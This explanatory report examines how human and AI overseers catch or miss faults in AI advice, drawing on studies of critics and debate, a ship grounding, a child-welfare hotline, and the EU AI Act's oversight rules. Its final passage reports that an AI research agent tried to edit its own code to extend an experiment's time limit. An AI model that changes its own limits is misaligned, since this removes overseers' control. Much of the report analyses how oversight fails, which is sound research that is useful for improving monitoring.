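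In fact, 30% did. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of the 40, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so the ones that got through were those it hadn't checked.

The reviewer correctly calculated from the costs in its instructions that a 3% error rate didn't justify a check, but the 3% figure was wrong. Lijo then added an instruction to treat the adviser's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified but still checked nothing. Leaving the figure out may work better. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection, but warning about it did not.

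The experiment was limited to one model and to planted errors, but mathematics provides a related example. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics review proofs. On one problem, a critic that had followed the whole process accepted incomplete versions seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. Starting fresh does not guarantee accuracy, however. On other problems, one critic passed a wrong proof and another kept rejecting a proof that human referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

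### What does a person add when the adviser knows more?

A person overseeing an AI adviser that knows more than they do can make the results worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model and knew that it was right most of the time. They got 71% of the answers right, but would have got 75% right if they had accepted all of the model's answers.

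Giving people time to do research didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching the model's answer online. Half also got a model-written list of points to investigate. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

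Earlier results had looked more promising. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the participants probably gained from knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still help if she is better on some identifiable group of cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with 1,918 AI-written sentences in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an average person. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences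 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

That gain is about 30 sentences, and it depends on confidence being low when the machine is wrong, because people would never see the mistakes it made with high confidence.

AI assistance also improved legal review in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people reviewed requests for rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Without help, they did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. With the assistant, they generally did better than either people or the AI alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few on points that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly.

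### Critiques

A checker can also write a critique describing a suspected fault, which may be easier to verify than the advice itself. For example, if the critique includes an input that makes a program crash, a person only has to run the program on that input to confirm the fault.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested an AI critic that reviews computer code. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

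Judging a second AI's objections is hardest in technical subjects. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers without planted errors, and a panel judged their objections. Among the leading systems, 3% of general objections were clearly false, compared with 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. An overseer who can't do the math has little hope of telling which mathematical objections to take seriously.

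### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In the early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence to the judge.

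More recent tests with human judges are positive but weaker than they first appear. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, but a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a conversation with a single adviser.

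Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give the final 57.6% a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. So it's unclear whether the debate group ended up doing better than chance.

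Both experiments also asked people to choose between two opposing claims, whereas an overseer usually faces advice she has good reason to believe. Recchia and colleagues came closer to that situation by showing half the participants in their first study an argument for each answer. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but they did make participants more accurate on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

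In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right answers it rejected. The critic therefore made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more likely to reject answers. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of debate made no measurable difference.

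In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and debate didn't help. The judge also checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and took the critic's word as evidence. The way advisers interact matters too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better when the two advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

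### Do people judge better, or just trust the critic?

The study by Jain and colleagues gives the most direct answer for people, because its fact-checker was a model that checked another model's output. They varied what the fact-checker showed people on the 280 doubtful sentences. When people saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they were right 79.3% of the time if the fact-checker's own verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. If its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

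Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. People had moved their trust to the checker. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing people two opposing cases prevented the losses but also removed the gains.

Sending the doubtful sentences to people who saw only the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unaided people. Some of that increase may be due to practice, since the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and many of the same people could take part again.

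People can also make too little use of a checker. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, but they rarely changed their own ratings. Their reluctance to change protected them from the judge's mistakes, but it also meant they missed most of its help.

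None of these experiments tested rare faults. The fact-checker was wrong on about 40% of the sentences that Jain's participants saw, which gave them plenty of reason to doubt it. People would probably trust a critic more if it were wrong once in a hundred cases, and they might then stop checking its objections or stop looking at advice it had passed.

The best display can also change as people learn. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised participants, unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Showing the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were without it.

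## What happens when organisations and laws depend on human overseers?

Outside the laboratory, human oversight has had mixed results. In 1995, a ship's officers followed a faulty position display for more than a day, until the ship ran aground. Two decades later, staff at a US child-welfare hotline often went against incorrect risk scores, apparently without knowing the software was faulty. Both groups had other evidence, but their jobs gave them very different reasons to use it.

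### A ship 17 miles off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The ship drifted west, and about 33 hours later it hit a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

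The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), identifies several independent sources that could have revealed the error.

| Independent evidence | What it could have revealed | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a radio positioning system that uses stations on land | The ship's true position | The officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed |
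| Depth sounder | Water far shallower than on the planned route | Its alarm was still on the harbour setting of zero metres |
| Buoys marking the shipping lane | The ship was outside the lane | The chief officer mistook another buoy for the first marker, and the second officer never saw the next one |
| Radar | Nantucket, less than 10 miles away | The second officer was using a range of 6 miles |
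| Lookouts | Red lights on Nantucket's radio towers, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |

When the master asked about the missing buoy, the second officer said he had seen it. He later testified that he had said so because the GPS showed the ship on course.

The crew checked the ship's position using the same faulty data. The officers plotted it on a paper chart every hour using GPS, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map. The master visited the bridge repeatedly and compared the two. The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions were nearly identical, so the alarm did not sound.

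The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the gap would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

The GPS receiver did give a warning, a one-second chirp and the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marking. Earlier GPS failures had made the electronic map jump about and had usually set off the position alarm, so the officers had learned to expect visible signs of a failure, which this time they could not see from where they sat.

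According to the NTSB, an automatic comparison of GPS with Loran-C might have prevented the accident. The navigator expected the two positions to agree to within a mile, even near Bermuda. If the drift was steady, an alarm set for a two-mile difference would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has helped by turning government records about the family into a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating them.

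For a time, faulty database queries fed zeros into the software in place of some true values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the software should have shown.

| What the worker saw | Calls included | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All calls with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Only calls that should not have had it | 57% |
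| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was right or too high | About 30% |

Workers were especially good at going against scores that were too low. Those calls looked about 0.8 standard deviations more worrying to them than other calls with similar scores, on the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory. Their concern seems to have been justified, because when they investigated calls in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

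They were not as good at correcting scores that were too high, and the correction was clear only in the highest range. They investigated 57% of the calls with a mistaken "mandatory" label, compared with about 45% of calls overall. Some of those families may have had true scores just below the cut-off, so many of these investigations may have been reasonable. But an unnecessary investigation can also harm a family.

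If a call convinced a worker that a child was in danger, she could override the score and investigate without noticing that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the glitch if the software had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not. Workers therefore corrected many decisions without diagnosing the fault. They still took the software into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that merited a "mandatory" label, up from 58% before.

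Staff could make these corrections because they knew about each case. They had heard the caller's account, and they had access to the family's records and time to read them. Those records still held the correct values when the software received zeros. The staff had also learned to interpret such records before the software existed, so people hired later might not do as well.

Most of the errors were small, and the study looked back at past decisions, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered most. The software's corrected score is only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong.

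### What an overseer needs

Overseers need access to other evidence, but the ship's officers had plenty of it and could still complete their routine tasks using GPS alone. A call worker, by contrast, has to hear the call to do her job. An organisation that wants people to use independent evidence should therefore make it part of work they already do. If the master had told his officers to plot the hourly position from Loran-C, the same few minutes of work would have exposed the error.

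The officers had 33 hours to notice the fault, with good visibility and calm seas for at least the last part of the voyage. A shorter deadline would have made oversight harder, but more time would not have saved the ship, because time helps overseers only if they have a reason to check.

Overseers also need the authority to disagree. At the hotline, workers left about a third of "mandatory" calls uninvestigated, even though each one required a supervisor's approval. The second officer could take over the steering whenever he liked, but this authority was useless until he suspected something. He took over as soon as the ship lurched off course.

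Feedback on outcomes should teach people when to be suspicious, but it can be misleading or absent. Each hourly plot on the *Royal Majesty* appeared to confirm the previous one. At the hotline, a visit to the family can show whether an investigation was needed, but nobody visits if the worker decides against investigating. A worker who wrongly accepts a low score may therefore hear nothing more unless someone reports the family again.

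### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken. Several correspond to conditions that the two cases suggest.

| Condition | Assumption that the EDPS rejects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | Overseers have suitable means to override the system | Polish job-centre advisers saw an algorithm's profiles of job seekers in a form that was hard to check |
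| Time | Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked time to challenge cancer treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended |
| Authority | Overseers have the authority to decide | In 2020, advisers to the UK's exam regulator had no power to change how it used its grading algorithm |

These problems combined in the Polish case. All advisers were formally allowed to override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

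None of the twelve assumptions is directly about feedback, although the EDPS recommends feedback elsewhere. Its example is airport X-ray machines that insert images of fictional threats and immediately show screeners whether they missed one.

The list also suggests that overseers need a reason to object, a condition that the ship and hotline cases do not show. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, then sent debt notices to people whose figures did not match. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power to stop them. But their targets rewarded them for issuing more notices, and many processed them without proper review.

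The EDPS describes this as overseers lacking "fitting intentions", but management set the targets. It also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests first. More training in how the system works would not solve that problem.

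Some other assumptions concern the machine. One is that it will hand control to a person in situations it can't handle. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot couldn't detect such a situation and kept steering. Another is that explanations improve oversight. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, wrong advice on antidepressants reduced their accuracy when it came with simple, limited explanations. The hotline's software gave no explanations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have helped, because a neat summary of the records could have discouraged workers from opening them.

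The EDPS recommends regular external audits to check whether oversight is genuine, including how heavily overseers rely on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, because careful officers would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right that often. The auditor needs to know how often officers followed the system when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to estimate the equivalent rate for the hotline.

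### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets out duties for overseeing high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, which INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, counts five things that the overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
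- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop the system.

The developer must make these possible "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the text reproduced in *Article 14 human oversight*. Article 26(2) separately requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

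As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the general date.

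Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Developers who follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

A standard for oversight will be difficult to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. The easiest way for a developer to show that it had supported awareness would be to include a warning. But the manual for the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot already cautioned that if the system worked faultlessly, "it could happen that the navigator loses interest". The ship also had manual steering and a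 receiver that displayed its own failure, so someone checking its features against the five points could have ticked most of them.

Testing overseers with known faults would be more informative than checking for features, because it would measure which faults they catch. It would also cover causes of automation bias that awareness doesn't address. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on developers and deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can't control how many cases a hospital gives each clinician.

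Neither the five points nor Article 26(2) specifically mentions time, independent evidence or feedback on outcomes. A regulator could treat some of these as part of "support" or effective oversight, but the wording could also allow an employer to give a trained, authorised overseer only thirty seconds per case.

The Act comes closest to requiring independent evidence when systems identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), which DATUREX reproduces, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds most if neither person knows the other's answer, as the EDPS notes of two-person review generally, and if they don't both rely on the same evidence, such as a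 single blurred photograph.

### When the overseer takes the blame

Suppose a clinician approves a drafted note that relies on another patient's test result, and every screen she can open shows the same wrong result. She could not have found the fault however carefully she checked, but the record shows that she approved the note. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe people in this position as "moral crumple zones". They take the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

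Negligence generally depends on whether someone took reasonable care, so the clinician may have a good defence. To use it, she would need to show what was on her screen and how much time she had, but the hospital or the software company probably controls the records of both. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using AI agents guarantee access to the records relevant to an incident and allow independent review. These measures would also help people who oversee AI advice.

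Even an overseer with good evidence will miss some faults. If her employer punishes her for each miss, she can protect herself by rejecting more advice, but the punishment won't make her better at telling right advice from wrong.

Overseers can still be at fault. On the *Royal Majesty*, the second officer had strong evidence that something was wrong, ignored it, and misled the master about the buoy. The NTSB named his inaction as one of the probable causes, alongside the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, and deficiencies in the equipment and procedures. He had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident and had received three weeks of on-the-job training. The company let him go afterwards, but replacing him would not fix the unconnected GPS alarm.

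An inquiry should therefore establish what evidence the overseer had, how long she had to use it, and what would have happened to her if she had objected. When a controller misses a critical alert, for example, the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends asking why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts and why the procedures did not guide the controller to intervene in time, rather than why she did not stop the failure.

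### The case for keeping human review

The hotline shows what an organisation could lose by removing human overseers. Suppose 100 calls have scores between 11 and 15 that are too low. At the rates above, workers would investigate about 60 of them, but a county that relied on the displayed score alone might investigate only 30. If more than half of the additional 30 investigations also led the county to open a case, at least 15 more families would get help because workers used their judgement.

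People can also use information that nobody thought to put into the software, such as the fear in a caller's voice.

Review after a complaint may be easier than routine review. Someone who appeals against a decision has usually noticed a possible fault and can supply evidence that the original overseer never saw. Faults are probably more common in appealed decisions too, so the reviewer has more reason to look carefully. But people can appeal only if they know about the decision and have the means to challenge it, so appeals can't replace checks beforehand.

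The EDPS warns that a company may test its software less thoroughly because it expects human reviewers to catch the errors. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. A hospital could apply this by asking whether it would still accept the software's fault rate if clinicians caught only the share of faults they catch in tests.

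Individual review also works best alongside audits of the whole system, because the two cover different failures. Call workers corrected decisions one at a time while the software kept receiving the zeros. An auditor who compared its inputs with the original records could have found the cause. But the EDPS notes that when auditors review a sample of past decisions, the harm may already have happened, and people whose cases were not in the sample get no protection.

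### From advice to action

AI agents make oversight harder because they act as well as advise. A user gives an agent a goal, and it makes a plan and carries it out by running programs, editing files or using websites. Passi and Singh argue that because the user lets the agent decide how to do the task, she has to check its methods as well as its result. An early mistake can affect everything the agent does next, and some of its actions can't be undone.

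Faults that are rare in each step can also be common in a whole task. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a fault that the agent does not correct. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At that rate, checking the task may well be worthwhile, but the overseer might have to check all 200 steps to find a fault.

An agent's log can give an overseer a lot to read without making the fault easy to find. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Looking up the cities on a map would probably be quicker, but many tasks have no such shortcut.

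Checking only the result can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

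A well-chosen display can make some of these checks quick. For another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't alternate, something is wrong with the analysis. As in an ecological interface, a known relation makes a fault visible. But if an agent passes data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that starts at one, each label may attach to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

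Passi and Singh did not measure how often people miss agents' faults, and the scientists in their fieldwork reviewed research tasks after the agents had finished. They argue that supervising a running agent is even harder. This is plausible, because the overseer has to interpret the same large amount of information before the next action, but they did not test it experimentally.

Developers often make the agent ask permission before important actions, which turns its next action back into advice that needs consent. If the agent in the 200-step example asked for approval at every step, and each approval took 30 seconds, the overseer would need 100 minutes for one task. If it asked only before five irreversible steps, she could take five minutes over each and finish in 25. She would still need to know what the earlier steps had done. If an agent asked permission to publish the fruit-fly result,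 the number on her screen would look correct even if an earlier step had introduced an error.

Limits set before the agent starts don't depend on anyone noticing a fault in time. A user can restrict which files it may change or how much computing time it may use. But the agent must not be able to change these limits. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, an agent for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.
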